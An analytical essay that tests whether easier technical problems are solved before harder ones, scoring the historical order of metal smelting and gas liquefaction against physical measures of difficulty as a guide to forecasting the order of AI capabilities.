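# Are easier technical problems solved first? The historical record and its use in forecasting AI

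## What it means for one technical problem to be harder than another

Forecasters of technology often assume that people solve easier technical problems before harder ones. For artificial intelligence (AI), this assumption predicts that systems will learn to do the things they cannot yet do in roughly the order of how hard those things look. Older technologies offer a test of the assumption because historians can date the first success on many problems, such as smelting a given metal, liquefying a given gas, factoring a given number, or flying. But the test also requires a way to judge which problems were harder without using those dates.

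The order in which technologies arrive matters to planners because technologies interact. If AI systems learn to repair software before they learn to break into it, defenders get a head start, and the opposite order gives attackers one, even if both abilities arrive within the same few years. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2024) propose using such interactions to reduce risk by delaying or halting technologies that raise a risk and speeding up defensive, safety or substitute technologies, a policy they call risk-sensitive innovation. Anyone who wants to follow it needs some idea of the order that would come about without intervention, since spending money to speed up a defence achieves little if the defence was going to arrive first anyway. The essay *Slower tech development can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now* separates the order in which technologies arrive from how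 gradually they arrive and how far off they are. The claim about easy and hard problems concerns only the order, which a forecaster could get right even if every predicted date was wrong by twenty years.

If "harder" means "solved later", the claim that easier technical problems are solved first is true by definition, and no historical evidence could count against it. For example, it is natural to say that computers played strong chess before they could drive through a city because driving is harder, and then to cite the longer time driving took as evidence that it is harder. This definition is also useless for forecasting, because the problems a forecaster cares about have not been solved yet.

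A more careful definition can still be circular. The essay *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* models a problem's difficulty as a threshold D: nothing happens until people have spent D resources on the problem, and then it is completely solved. D is an amount of resources rather than a date, but nobody can observe it until the problem is solved, and then only from the record of what people spent. If work on two problems starts in the same year and they receive equal funding each year after that, the one with the smaller D must be solved first, so ranking them by D is the same as ranking them by solution date.

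When funding is unequal, a harder problem can be solved before an easier one. A problem that needs 100 person-years of work takes two people fifty years, while one that needs 1,000 takes a hundred people only ten. Difficulty, meaning the effort a problem would take to solve with the knowledge and tools of a given time, therefore has to be kept separate from the people, money and computing power that actually went into it. *Eurekometrics* (Arbesman and Christakis 2011), which proposes studying discoveries themselves and not just the publications about them, draws a similar distinction. It separates physical size and informational complexity, which are properties of the thing discovered, from money, time and effort. Testing whether easier problems are solved first requires a measure of such properties, or an opinion about difficulty written down before the outcome.

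### Measures that do not use the dates

The simplest candidate for a measure of difficulty is a physical quantity such as size. Arbesman (2009), in *Quantifying the Ease of Scientific Discovery*, assumed that larger mammals and minor planets (mostly asteroids) are easier to find than smaller ones, and that light chemical elements are easier to find than heavy ones, which tend to be rarer and less stable. He averaged the size of each year's finds and fitted an exponential decay curve. The mean diameter of newly found minor planets halved about every 28 years between 1802 and 2008, and the curve fitted closely (R² of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect fit). The mean size of newly described mammals fell at nearly the same rate from 1760, but with far more scatter (R² of 0.31). For the elements, he measured ease by the inverse of atomic weight, which halved about every 93 years (R² of 0.35). On average,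 the easier finds came first in all three fields, though there were many exceptions among mammals and elements.

Arbesman and Christakis call size "a crude proxy" for difficulty. One reason is that most mammals are small, so the decline in the size of newly found mammals may partly reflect what was left to find. Finding an animal also differs in kind from solving a technical problem, and they concede that new computational methods have no property as easy to measure as the diameter of an asteroid. A historian who already knows the dates could also look for a quantity that happens to match them, which would make the reasoning circular again. A physical measure is useful when there is a reason, apart from the dates, why more of the quantity should make the job harder.

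For other problems, one can calculate how much work a solution takes, such as the number of steps a known method needs to factor a number of a given length, or the number of positions a program would have to examine to work out a board game completely. This count doesn't depend on when the problem was solved, but it does depend on the method. A better algorithm may reduce the work for one problem far more than for another, so a ranking from 1970 need not hold in 1990. Many problems also have no such count. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, distinguishes exercises, where the method is clear, from problems proper, which nobody at first knows how to answer, and counts are available mostly for exercises. The Goldbach conjecture (that every even number above two is the sum of two primes) has no agreed procedure for settling it, so there are no steps to count. *How to treat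 problems of unknown difficulty* gives it as an example of a task whose difficulty nobody knows even to within a factor of ten.

In cases like that, we can rely only on judgements recorded in advance. AI Impacts' *Possible Empirical Investigations* (2015), a list of research ideas from a group that studies AI forecasting, includes a search for old descriptions of the AI problem that would give "unbiased (though uninformed)" breakdowns of it. The weakness of such breakdowns is that people who have not solved a problem do not know what solving it involves.

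The errors such people make are easiest to see when they had to estimate costs. *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981) examined 44 chemical and energy plants, most of them first of their kind. Early estimates of capital cost were repeatedly too low. Most of the variation in the error was associated with how far the technology departed from that of earlier plants, how fully planners had defined the project and its site, and how complex the plant was. Inflation, new regulations, strikes and bad weather were not the main causes of the underestimates.

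This pattern distorts a ranking more than a uniform error would. If the estimators had understated every cost by half, the order from cheapest to most expensive would have stayed the same. But an error that grows with novelty makes new things look cheap beside familiar ones, and it can reverse the order. Merrow and colleagues found that planners can know these characteristics early, so a forecaster may be able to correct part of the error by raising the estimated difficulty of whatever is newest and least well specified.

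Unlike a solution date, a recorded judgement of difficulty can be tested against failed attempts before anyone solves the problem. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide for people who build tests of AI systems, advises designers to state what will make a task hard and then read the logs of failed attempts. If every attempt fails for some other reason, the designer has to change the instructions, the environment or the claim about difficulty.

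### Difficulty before and after the work

It is safer to rank problems by judgements of difficulty made before they were solved, because people who know the answer judge badly how hard it was to find. American patent law protects only inventions that were not obvious when someone made them, yet courts decide this later, knowing that the invention worked. *Patently Non-Obvious* (Mandel 2006) tested the effect of this hindsight experimentally and found that it distorted decisions more than anyone had anticipated. Jury instructions that named the bias and warned against it did not reduce the effect. Applying this result to the history of technology is an extrapolation, but a historian who ranks old problems today is in much the same position as the court, and if warnings do not help, good intentions probably won't either. The bias also favours the claim that easier problems are solved first,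 because it makes problems look easier once they have been solved.

Revising a judgment of difficulty after the fact is not always bias, though. According to *The AI Progress Paradox*, an essay on why AI milestones mislead, people in the early days of computing assumed that a machine would have to master thinking to play chess. Then programmers built decent chess programs that did little more than search through possible moves. Observers learned something true about chess from this. It is a mistake, however, to believe that it had been obvious all along and then list chess as easy in a table of what people expected.

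Estimates of a problem's difficulty can also rise while people are working on it. The essay's main example is driverless cars. In 2007, teams produced promising results in the Urban Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US defence department's research agency. Sixteen years and millions of driverless miles later, companies were still meeting new obstacles, such as fire scenes, wet concrete and people who put traffic cones on a car's hood to confuse it. The early obstacles had hidden the later ones, because a car has to hold its lane before it can go far enough to meet a fire engine. Cancer research went similarly. Researchers needed drugs that attacked cancer cells before they could find that a drug that worked for one patient did nothing for another, and that they were dealing with many diseases under one name.

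Failure to solve a problem raises the estimate of its difficulty, even if no new obstacle turns up. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* gives a simple model of this. Suppose an observer is confident that a problem needs between 10 and 10,000 person-years and gives every doubling within that range the same probability. If x is the bottom of the range and y the top, the chance of solving the problem within z person-years is log(z/x) / log(y/x). For z = 100 that is one third, and the observer's median estimate at the start is about 316 person-years. If 100 person-years pass without a solution, the range shrinks to between 100 and 10,000, and the median roughly triples to 1,000.

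That calculation treats all effort as alike. Wu's model drops this assumption, and the result is less tidy. A solver tries approaches that may be valid or flawed, on a problem that may be easy or hard. A flawed approach never works, while a valid one works sooner on an easy problem. Let h be the chance that an approach has yielded nothing after a certain amount of effort if the problem is hard, e the same chance if it is easy, and d the probability of "hard" at the outset. After N approaches have each received that much effort in vain, the probability that the problem is hard is

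d·hᴺ / (d·hᴺ + (1 − d)·eᴺ).

Suppose a problem is equally likely to be hard or easy, each approach has a 50% chance of being valid, and valid approaches succeed at twice the rate on easy problems. Let one unit of effort be the average that a valid approach needs on a hard problem. After one unit of effort, an approach has a probability h = 0.684 of having failed if the problem is hard and e = 0.568 if it is easy. If four approaches have each failed after one unit, the probability that the problem is hard rises from 50% to 68%. If each has failed after five units, that probability is only 51%. By then a valid approach would almost certainly have succeeded on either kind of problem, so the solver concludes from the long run of failure that all four were flawed, and effort on a flawed approach is no evidence about difficulty.

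The same ambiguity appears in current AI systems on a scale of minutes. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) tested coding agents, AI systems that repair software faults on their own, and found that the same model sometimes failed to repair a fault on one run and succeeded on another. One failed run is therefore poor evidence that a task is beyond the system, let alone that the task is hard.

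### Scoring an order

Two measures compare a ranking by difficulty with the dates of solution, one pair of problems at a time. The pairwise hit rate is the share of all pairs in which people solved the easier problem first. Kendall's tau, a standard measure of agreement between two rankings, is the number of pairs in the expected order minus the number in the reverse order, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from 1 for perfect agreement, through 0 for no association, to −1 for an exact reversal. If there are no ties, tau is twice the hit rate minus one.

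If four problems, A to D from easiest to hardest, were solved in the order A, C, B, D, five of the six pairs would be in the expected order (A before B, A before C, A before D, B before D, C before D) and one, B and C, would be reversed. The hit rate would be 5 out of 6, or 0.83, and tau would be (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. If D had been solved first and the others in order, three pairs would be reversed and tau would be 0. Neither measure depends on how many years separate the solutions or on how much easier B was than C.

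A high score on a short list is weak evidence. Four problems can be ordered in 24 ways, and four of those orders score at least 5 out of 6, so a random order scores that high one time in six.

The score also depends on which problems are listed, and lists tend to consist of solved ones. Suppose five problems are ranked from easiest to hardest. The first, third, fourth and fifth were solved in that order, and the second is still open. In a table of solved problems, all 6 pairs are in the expected order. But the second problem belongs in the table too, because the other four were solved before it, whether or not it is ever solved. Including it adds one pair in the expected order and three in the reverse order, which lowers the hit rate to 7 out of 10 and tau from 1 to 0.4. Including open problems can also raise a score, if the open ones are the hard ones. A pair is left out of the count only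 when both problems are open, because their order is not yet known.

Records of open problems should include how much work each has received. On the threshold model, fruitless effort sets a lower bound on D. The bound is high if thousands of people have tried for a century, but close to zero if nobody has tried, in which case the problem may be unsolved more because of neglect than difficulty. This information is scarce because research on problem-solving also focuses more on successes. *A Detailed Characterization of the Expert Problem-Solving Process in Science and Engineering* (2020) drew on experts' recollections of problems they had solved, and acknowledges that this design may have missed decisions experts make only when they fail.

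The record also tends to leave out dull problems. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* makes this criticism of the evidence for Moravec's paradox, the claim that tasks people find hard tend to be easy for machines, and the reverse. Measuring the brightness of an image and playing tic-tac-toe are easy for both. Programmers deal with thousands of such tasks, but AI researchers leave them out of the comparison because they are not interesting. Each omission removes pairs in which the easier task was solved first, so a list of interesting problems will tend to make human difficulty look like a worse guide to which problems are solved first than it is. Choosing the problems by a rule before looking up when they were solved avoids this bias. For example, the list could include every gas that chemists knew in a certain year, whether or not anyone had liquefied it.

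## Extracting metals from their ores

Metals suit this test because the main obstacle to producing most of them is a chemical bond, and chemists can measure its strength without knowing when anyone first broke it. Many ores are oxides, compounds of a metal with oxygen, or become oxides when roasted in air. Smelting removes the oxygen. Charcoal burning in limited air gives off carbon monoxide, which at a high enough temperature takes oxygen from the ore and becomes carbon dioxide, leaving the metal. The more stable the oxide, the harder it is to smelt with charcoal.

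Chemists express the stability of an oxide through the change in free energy, the energy available to do work, when the oxide forms:

ΔG = ΔH − TΔS

Here ΔG is the change in free energy, ΔH is the heat the reaction absorbs (negative if it releases heat), T is the absolute temperature, and ΔS is the change in entropy, which is roughly disorder. A reaction can proceed on its own only if ΔG is negative. To compare oxides, chemists calculate ΔG for forming each one from the same quantity of oxygen. A large negative value means the oxide is very stable.

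In 1944 the chemist Harold Ellingham plotted these free energies against temperature for many reactions on one graph. Nearly every line for a metal oxide slopes upwards, because forming a solid oxide uses up oxygen gas. This lowers the entropy, and the loss counts for more as the temperature rises. The line for carbon monoxide slopes downwards, because two molecules of that gas form for every molecule of oxygen used. As Kiel University's *Free Enthalpy of Reduction Processes* explains, carbon can begin to reduce a metal oxide (strip it of oxygen) at the temperature where their lines cross.

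Tables that the U.S. Geological Survey published in 1995 contain the data needed to calculate where the lines for iron and carbon monoxide cross. When iron oxide (FeO) forms from one mole of oxygen at 25 °C (298 K), ΔH is −544 kJ and ΔG is −503 kJ. The entropy change is therefore (−544 + 503) / 298, or about −0.138 kJ per kelvin, and the line for iron is −544 + 0.138T. The same arithmetic gives −221 − 0.178T for carbon monoxide. The lines cross at about 1,020 K, or 750 °C. Föll's *Free Enthalpy of Reduction or Oxidation Processes* gives the same temperature for the last step in reducing iron ore. The calculation ignores how ΔH and ΔS vary with temperature, but these changes are small enough to ignore according to DoITPoMS's *Ellingham Diagrams*, a University of Cambridge teaching text.

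### Eleven metals in order

The table lists eleven metals from the easiest to reduce to the hardest. The energies come from the Geological Survey's tables, except the one for silver, which comes from OpenStax's *Standard Thermodynamic Properties for Selected Substances*. The temperatures are calculated by the method shown for iron. They are minimums, and a working furnace usually had to be hotter, for example to melt copper so that it ran together. The dates are rounded, and those before 1700 are approximate.

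| Metal | ΔG of the oxide at 25 °C (kJ per mole of O₂) | Carbon can reduce it above | First production | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | no stable oxide | no reduction needed | 4600 BC | collecting native metal |
| Silver | −22 | heat alone is enough (190 °C) | 4th millennium BC | smelting silver-bearing lead ore, then burning off the lead |
| Copper | −296 | 90 °C | 5000 BC | smelting with charcoal |
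| Lead | −378 | 300 °C | by 4000 BC | smelting with charcoal |
| Nickel | −422 | 430 °C | 1751 | heating a purified ore with charcoal |
| Cobalt | −428 | 480 °C | about 1735 | heating a roasted ore with charcoal |
| Tin | −516 | 650 °C | by 3000 BC | smelting with charcoal |
| Iron | −503 | 750 °C | 2nd millennium BC | smelting to a solid lump, then hammering |
| Zinc | −641 | 990 °C | 9th to 12th century AD | heating with charcoal in a closed vessel and condensing the vapour |
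| Titanium | −889 | 1,720 °C | 1910 | reducing the chloride with sodium |
| Aluminium | −1,055 | 2,040 °C | 1825 | reducing the chloride with potassium |

People produced the easier metal first in 44 of the 55 pairs, a pairwise hit rate of 0.80 (Kendall's tau is 0.60). Fewer than 1% of random orders would score that high. The list consists of well-known metals and was not drawn up by a rule, so a different selection could change the score.

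Ranking the metals by their energies at room temperature, rather than at furnace temperature, would get one more pair wrong and lower the hit rate to 0.78. Tin oxide is slightly more stable than iron oxide at room temperature but less stable above about 210 °C. Furnace-temperature energies are the better measure because smelters worked with hot ore, a reason that doesn't depend on the dates.

Kiel University's page puts the limit of an ancient smelter's reduction zone at about 1,200 °C. Titanium and aluminium lie well above that limit, and nobody produced either before the nineteenth century. The other nine metals lie below it, and six of them were in use in antiquity. The measure is much worse at ordering the five metals that came last (zinc, cobalt, nickel, aluminium and titanium), getting only six of the ten pairs right.

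### How much the ancient dates matter

Dates for the oldest metals depend on what archaeologists have found so far. Miljana Radivojević, Thilo Rehren and their colleagues identified copper slag, the waste from smelting, at Belovode in Serbia and dated it to about 5000 BC. This extended the record of copper smelting by about 500 years, according to Science News' *Serbian site may have hosted first copper makers*. Another such find could change the order of gold, silver, copper and lead. In the table, three of the six pairs among these metals are reversed. The hit rate would be 0.85 if all six were in the expected order and 0.75 if all six were reversed.

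The date for tin also depends on the definition used. EBSCO's *Metals and metallurgy*, a general reference article, reports that people were obtaining tin ores by 3000 BC. But *Tainted ores and the rise of tin bronzes in Eurasia* describes a piece of bronze foil from Pločnik, also in Serbia, made in the mid-fifth millennium BC. It came from ore containing both copper and tin, so smelters had reduced tin oxide long before anyone is known to have handled tin as a separate metal. Dating tin by this foil moves it ahead of lead and silver and lowers the hit rate to 0.76.

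The date for iron is the least certain of all, but it hardly affects the score. Some of the earliest iron objects came from meteorites, which contain iron as metal, so archaeologists first have to establish whether an object was made from smelted iron. EBSCO's article dates the first iron to 2700 BC. *The Advent of a Technology* discusses Hittite texts from Anatolia, written between the seventeenth and fourteenth centuries BC, that seem to list smelted iron in royal inventories. Erb-Satullo (2019) reviews the Near Eastern evidence from iron's first appearance to its widespread adoption by about 600 BC. In *Reassessing Evidence for Early Iron Production in the Near East*, a later work on the Caucasus, Erb-Satullo (2023) urges caution about published claims of early ironworking debris. These dates span about two thousand years, but all fall after tin and before zinc, so every pair that includes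 iron keeps its order.

### Nickel and cobalt

Seven of the eleven reversed pairs involve nickel or cobalt. Without these two metals, the hit rate would be 0.89. Föll notes that both should be easier to smelt than iron. They melt at slightly lower temperatures than iron, so the heat required does not explain the reversals.

Nickel and cobalt ores are hard to process, though. Many contain arsenic and sulphur, and the metals tend to be mixed with each other and with iron or copper. German miners named both metals after goblins because the ores looked as if they should yield silver or copper but gave off poisonous fumes instead. A measure of difficulty that included driving off the arsenic and separating the metals would rank nickel and cobalt as harder, for reasons that do not depend on the dates. It would probably not rank them above iron. Sulphur alone can't explain the delay, since smelters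 in antiquity were already getting lead from its main ore, which is a sulphide.

A bigger obstacle was that nobody knew cobalt and nickel existed. Greek kings in Bactria, in what is now Afghanistan, issued coins of copper and nickel in the second century BC, so furnaces were already producing nickel as part of an alloy. Isolating it required someone to suspect that the ore contained an unknown metal, and then to test the product against all the known ones. The Swedish chemists Georg Brandt and Axel Cronstedt did this for cobalt and nickel respectively in the eighteenth century. By then, the search for elements, which began with practical needs, was coming to rely on controlled experiment and theory (Mingos 2019, *The Discovery of the Elements in the Periodic Table*). Physical properties don't measure how hard it is to think of looking for an unknown metal, so this exception mostly stands.

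### Zinc

Zinc is an exception because people learned to make it two thousand years or more after they learned to smelt iron, even though charcoal can reduce its oxide at about 1,000 °C, which an ancient furnace could reach. Zinc boils at 907 °C, so, as Föll points out, a furnace hot enough to smelt it turns all of the metal to vapour. In an ordinary furnace the vapour rises with the other gases, meets air and becomes zinc oxide again. The smelters of Zawar, in north-west India, solved this by heating the ore in closed clay vessels and leading the vapour down into a cooler chamber, where it condensed away from the air.

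Zinc is no longer an exception if the measure of difficulty includes boiling point, a physical property that anyone can look up. Zinc boils below its smelting temperature, so it leaves the ore as a vapour that readily recombines with oxygen. A low boiling point alone does not make a metal hard to extract. Mercury boils at 357 °C, but its vapour recombines with oxygen much less readily, so a crude condenser is enough, and people in antiquity already collected it by heating its ore. The explanation also fits brass, an alloy of copper and zinc that craftsmen made long before they could isolate zinc. They heated zinc ore and charcoal with pieces of copper in a closed crucible, where the copper absorbed the zinc vapour as it formed.

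### Platinum

Platinum is not in the table, and adding it would lower the hit rate. It occurs as grains of native metal and hardly reacts with anything, so the stability of its oxide places it near the top, just after gold and silver. But Europeans learned to make it workable only in the later eighteenth century. With a date in the 1780s, platinum is in the wrong order relative to seven of the other eleven metals, and the hit rate falls to 48 out of 66 pairs, or 0.73.

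The obvious explanation is that platinum melts at 1,768 °C, far hotter than any charcoal furnace could get. Ranking each metal by its melting point or by the temperature at which carbon reduces its oxide, whichever is higher, moves platinum to second from last, where it fits well. But this lowers the hit rate for the original eleven metals from 0.80 to 0.73, because it ranks gold and copper as harder than zinc, and iron as harder than nickel and cobalt. Ancient smiths didn't need to reach iron's melting point of 1,538 °C, because their furnaces produced it as a spongy solid lump, called a bloom, which they could hammer into shape.

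Platinum could also be worked without melting it. Long before Columbus, metalworkers on the Pacific coast of what are now Ecuador and Colombia heated the grains with gold dust, which melted and bound them together. In the early nineteenth century the English chemist William Wollaston pressed platinum powder into blocks and forged them hot. A high melting point does make platinum harder to work, but counting it for platinum and ignoring it for iron would be choosing the measure to fit the dates. Platinum is still an exception, but a smaller one. Part of the delay was also unrelated to difficulty, because few people in Europe had seen platinum before samples arrived from South America in the 1740s.

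### Aluminium and titanium

Comparison with carbon no longer measures the difficulty of extracting the two hardest metals, aluminium and titanium, because chemists used a different method. They turned each oxide into a chloride and then removed the chlorine with sodium or potassium, which nobody had isolated before 1807. Hans Christian Ørsted produced aluminium this way in 1825, and Matthew Hunter made nearly pure titanium in 1910.

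Aluminium still ranks as harder to extract than titanium when we compare their chlorides, contrary to the expected order. From OpenStax's figures, forming the chloride releases about 419 kJ of free energy per mole of chlorine for aluminium and 369 kJ for titanium. Titanium is particularly difficult to keep pure, because the hot metal absorbs oxygen and nitrogen from the air, and small amounts of either make it brittle. Hunter therefore had to run the reaction in a sealed steel vessel. Ranking metals by how much contamination they tolerate would probably reverse the order of these two, but it would be of little use for the metals higher up the table.

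### Iron without a bronze age in Africa

In most of Africa south of the Sahara, archaeologists find no bronze age before ironworking. Niger and Mauritania have early copper sites, but across much of the continent iron was the first metal people smelted. The online encyclopedia Knowledge (XXG) dates ironworking at Gbabiri, in the Central African Republic, to 896–773 BC. Excavators found a furnace and a blacksmith's workshop there.

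This is the wrong way round by the measure in the table, and the chemistry makes it more puzzling. At a given temperature, whether an ore loses its oxygen depends on the ratio of carbon monoxide to carbon dioxide in the furnace. The Geological Survey's figures imply that at 1,200 °C copper oxide needs only about one molecule of carbon monoxide for every 3,000 of carbon dioxide, while iron oxide needs about three for every one. An ironworker therefore has to use more charcoal and control the air much more carefully, even if the furnace is no hotter than a coppersmith's.

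People in the Near East may have learned to smelt iron through their experience with copper. Erb-Satullo re-examined remains from Kvemo Bolnisi, a 3,000-year-old workshop in Georgia, and found that copper smelters there had added iron ore to their furnaces as a flux, a material that helps the waste rock melt and separate from the metal. He told Popular Science (*This ‘funny-looking rock’ holds 3,000 years of Iron Age secrets*) that such experimentation by copper workers was crucial to the development of iron metallurgy. The evidence is still thin. The Debrief reported that it comes from a reinterpretation of old material from a single site, where no unequivocal early iron blooms have been found.

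The African sequence shows that a society can adopt iron without first working copper. It may not show that people can invent iron smelting without copper, because archaeologists still dispute whether African smelters developed the process independently or learned it from people to the north or east. If they learned it, the measure of difficulty needs no change, because others had already worked out how to smelt iron and may well have started with copper. If they invented it, the best remaining explanation is the supply of ore. Iron ore is common across the continent, while copper and especially tin occur in far fewer places. A measure of difficulty that included the effort of finding ore would bring iron closer to copper, and might even put iron first in regions with no copper. But that measure would have to be local, so it could not be part of a single ranking for the whole world.

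## Liquefying the gases

Gases allow a cleaner test than metals because most of the difficulty of liquefying a gas depended on one physical quantity, its critical temperature, which is the same everywhere. No amount of pressure will liquefy a gas above its critical temperature. Chlorine's is 144 °C, so pressure alone can liquefy it at room temperature. Oxygen's is −119 °C, and helium's is −268 °C, about five degrees above absolute zero.

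A liquid holds together because its molecules attract one another. Pressure pushes them closer, but heat keeps them moving, and above the critical temperature they move too fast for the attraction to form a separate liquid. Squeezing then only makes the gas denser. In 1822 the French physicist Charles Cagniard de la Tour reached this limit by heating liquid ether in a sealed tube. *A Tribute to Wróblewski and Olszewski* (Kubbinga, 2010) reports that all of the ether became gas at about 200 °C, despite a pressure of 37 to 38 atmospheres. Thomas Andrews of Belfast introduced the term "critical temperature" in 1869, after long experiments on carbon dioxide.

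A few years later the Dutch physicist Johannes van der Waals derived the limit from a formula for how gases behave:

(P + a/V²)(V − b) = RT

Here P is the pressure, V the volume of one mole of gas, T the absolute temperature and R a constant. The number a measures how strongly the molecules attract one another, and b measures the space they take up. At low temperatures the formula gives two stable volumes for the same pressure, a small one for the liquid and a large one for the gas. The two merge at the critical temperature, which is 8a/(27Rb). Physicists can find a and b from measurements of the compressed gas, so they can estimate its critical temperature before anyone has liquefied it. Zygmunt Wróblewski, a physicist in Cracow, did this for hydrogen in the 1880s, according to Encyclopedia Britannica's *Liquid Gases* (1911).

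Apart from the dates, there is also a physical reason why a gas with a lower critical temperature should be harder to liquefy. A refrigerator that removes heat Q at temperature T and releases it in a room at temperature T₀ must do work of at least Q(T₀ − T)/T. In a room at 290 K (17 °C), removing one joule of heat takes at least 0.9 joules of work at oxygen's critical temperature, 8 at hydrogen's and 55 at helium's.

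### From pressure to cold

In 1823 Michael Faraday, at the Royal Institution in London, sealed a compound of chlorine and water in one arm of a bent glass tube and warmed it. The heat released chlorine gas, which built up pressure until it condensed as a yellow liquid in the other arm. Within weeks he had liquefied eight more gases in similar tubes and failed with five others.

These trials are a small test of whether easier problems are solved first, because Faraday made them all with the same equipment in the same few weeks, so effort was roughly equal. Apart from euchlorine, which was a mixture, the gases he liquefied that year all have critical temperatures of 31 °C or more. Four of the five he failed to liquefy (hydrogen, oxygen, boron trifluoride and silicon tetrafluoride) have critical temperatures below −10 °C. The exception is phosphine, at 52 °C. When Faraday tried phosphine again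 two decades later, only part of his sample liquefied, and he concluded that it was mixed with another gas.

By 1845 Faraday was combining pressure with cold. *On the Liquefaction and Solidification of Bodies Generally Existing as Gases* (1845) describes a bath of solid carbon dioxide and ether, which he cooled to −110 °C by placing it under an air pump. Using the bath and pressures of up to 50 atmospheres, he liquefied six more gases, including ethylene. Another six showed no sign of liquefying: hydrogen, oxygen, nitrogen, nitric oxide, carbon monoxide and coal gas, a mixture that contains methane.

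Other chemists tried pressure without cooling. Marcellin Berthelot compressed oxygen to 780 atmospheres in 1850, and Johann Natterer later compressed these "permanent" gases to 2,790 atmospheres, but neither produced a liquid. Both worked above the gases' critical temperatures, where no amount of pressure can liquefy them.

In December 1877 Louis-Paul Cailletet in Paris and Raoul Pictet in Geneva separately announced that they had liquefied oxygen. Cailletet compressed the gas to about 200 atmospheres at −29 °C and suddenly released the pressure. The gas cooled because it lost energy pushing its surroundings outward as it expanded, and for a moment he saw a mist. Pictet saw a jet. Neither man collected any liquid. Kubbinga notes that the critical temperature played no part in either man's work.

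In Cracow in April 1883, Wróblewski and the chemist Karol Olszewski cooled oxygen with liquid ethylene to about −130 °C, and at 20 atmospheres it became a liquid with a visible surface. They liquefied nitrogen and carbon monoxide within weeks, but not hydrogen. Cailletet had reported a fog of hydrogen too, but his expansion could have cooled the gas only to 44 K, which is above its critical temperature of 33 K. Encyclopedia Britannica concludes that what he saw was not liquid hydrogen.

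### How each liquid helped to make the next

The Cracow experiments used cascade cooling. The experimenter liquefies a gas by pressure at room temperature, then pumps away the vapour above the liquid. This makes the liquid boil, and it cools because the fastest molecules leave first. The cold liquid then chills a second gas below its critical temperature, so that pressure can liquefy it too, and the second liquid chills a third gas. *Investigations into the properties of substances at low temperatures* (Kamerlingh Onnes, 1913) describes a cascade at the Leiden laboratory in which methyl chloride liquefied ethylene and ethylene liquefied oxygen. The whole range of temperatures down to −217 °C was always available there.

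The lowest temperature a cascade can reach depends on its pumps. In *On the Liquefaction of Gases* (1895), Olszewski calculated that liquefying oxygen in quantity required boiling ethylene at a pressure of 40 to 100 millimetres of mercury, while nitrogen required 10 millimetres. Normal air pressure is 760 millimetres. In 1890 his pump was good enough only for oxygen. A year later, with a pump six times larger, he made 200 cubic centimetres of liquid air at a time.

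The cascade failed at hydrogen. The lowest temperature Olszewski reached, over solid nitrogen, was −225 °C, which is above hydrogen's critical temperature of −240 °C. He pointed out that no known gas was intermediate between nitrogen and hydrogen. Neon, which boils at −246 °C, is intermediate, but William Ramsay and Morris Travers discovered it only in 1898, a few weeks after James Dewar had liquefied hydrogen.

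Dewar used the Joule-Thomson effect, the change in temperature of a gas that passes through a narrow valve from high pressure to low. The molecules attract one another, so they slow down as they move apart, and the gas cools. But they also repel each other when they collide, which has a warming effect. At high temperatures the warming effect is larger, and the gas leaves the valve warmer than it entered. The temperature at which the two effects balance is the inversion temperature.

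Below that temperature, the cooling can accumulate. The cooled gas flows back past the pipe carrying in more compressed gas and chills it, so the next gas reaches the valve colder and leaves colder still, until some of it turns to liquid. Carl von Linde built the liquid-air industry on this process in the 1890s.

In van der Waals's theory the inversion temperature at low pressure is 2a/(Rb), or 6.75 times the critical temperature. Real gases depart from that multiple, but those with lower critical temperatures still tend to have lower inversion temperatures. Nitrogen's inversion temperature is about 620 K, so air cools at the valve even when it starts at room temperature. Hydrogen's is about 200 K, so hydrogen must first be cooled below that, which liquid air can do. Helium's is about 45 K. Liquid air is too warm to cool helium that far, but liquid hydrogen, which boils at 20 K, is cold enough.

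Experimenters also had to keep the gas cold. In 1892 Dewar put liquid air in a glass vessel with two walls and a vacuum between them. The vacuum cut evaporation to a fifth, and silvering the inner wall reduced the inflow of heat to about a thirtieth of that in an ordinary vessel. He liquefied hydrogen in such vessels in 1898.

Heike Kamerlingh Onnes learned from van der Waals's theory what starting temperature he needed. According to the theory, gases behave alike when their temperatures are expressed as multiples of their critical temperatures. Room temperature, 290 K, is 1.9 times oxygen's critical temperature, and 62 K, the temperature of oxygen boiling under a pump, is 1.9 times hydrogen's. A machine of the same design as one that could liquefy oxygen from room temperature should therefore be able to liquefy hydrogen from 62 K. Helium had to start at a higher multiple, since even hydrogen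 close to freezing is at nearly three times helium's critical temperature.

Before building the apparatus, Kamerlingh Onnes measured how helium responded to compression. He found that the temperature at which the effects of attractions and collisions between its atoms cancel out at low pressure was above hydrogen's freezing point, so the valve could cool it. The experiment in July 1908 began at 5:30 a.m., and he and his assistants first saw liquid helium at 6:30 p.m. He called his experience with the earlier cycles decisive.

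### Scoring the order

The table lists twelve gases from easiest to hardest to liquefy, with modern values for their critical temperatures. Each date is when someone first produced the liquid with a visible surface, which excludes the mists of 1877.

| Gas | Critical temperature (°C) | First liquefied | Means of cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | 144 | 1823 | none needed |
| Carbon dioxide | 31 | 1823 | none needed |
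| Ethylene | 9 | 1844 | solid carbon dioxide and ether |
| Methane | −82 | mid-1880s | liquid ethylene |
| Nitric oxide | −93 | mid-1880s | liquid ethylene |
| Oxygen | −119 | April 1883 | liquid ethylene |
| Argon | −122 | 1895 | liquid ethylene |
| Fluorine | −129 | 1897 | liquid oxygen |
| Carbon monoxide | −140 | April 1883 | liquid ethylene |
| Nitrogen | −147 | April 1883 | liquid ethylene and sudden expansion |
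| Hydrogen | −240 | 1898 | liquid air and a valve |
| Helium | −268 | 1908 | liquid hydrogen and a valve |

Methane and nitric oxide were liquefied too close together in time to order, which leaves 65 pairs. The easier gas was liquefied first in 54 of them, a pairwise hit rate of 0.83. Kendall's tau is 0.66, compared with 0.60 for the metals.

All eleven reversals fall among the seven gases from methane to nitrogen. Within that group, the easier gas came first in only 9 of 20 pairs, no better than chance, while the other 45 pairs are all in the expected order. Ethylene boiling at −150 °C explains both results. Once experimenters had it, they could reach all seven critical temperatures, and the order depended on which gas someone tried first and whether a sample existed. Critical temperature predicts which coolant a gas requires, but it predicts little about the order of gases that the same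 coolant can liquefy.

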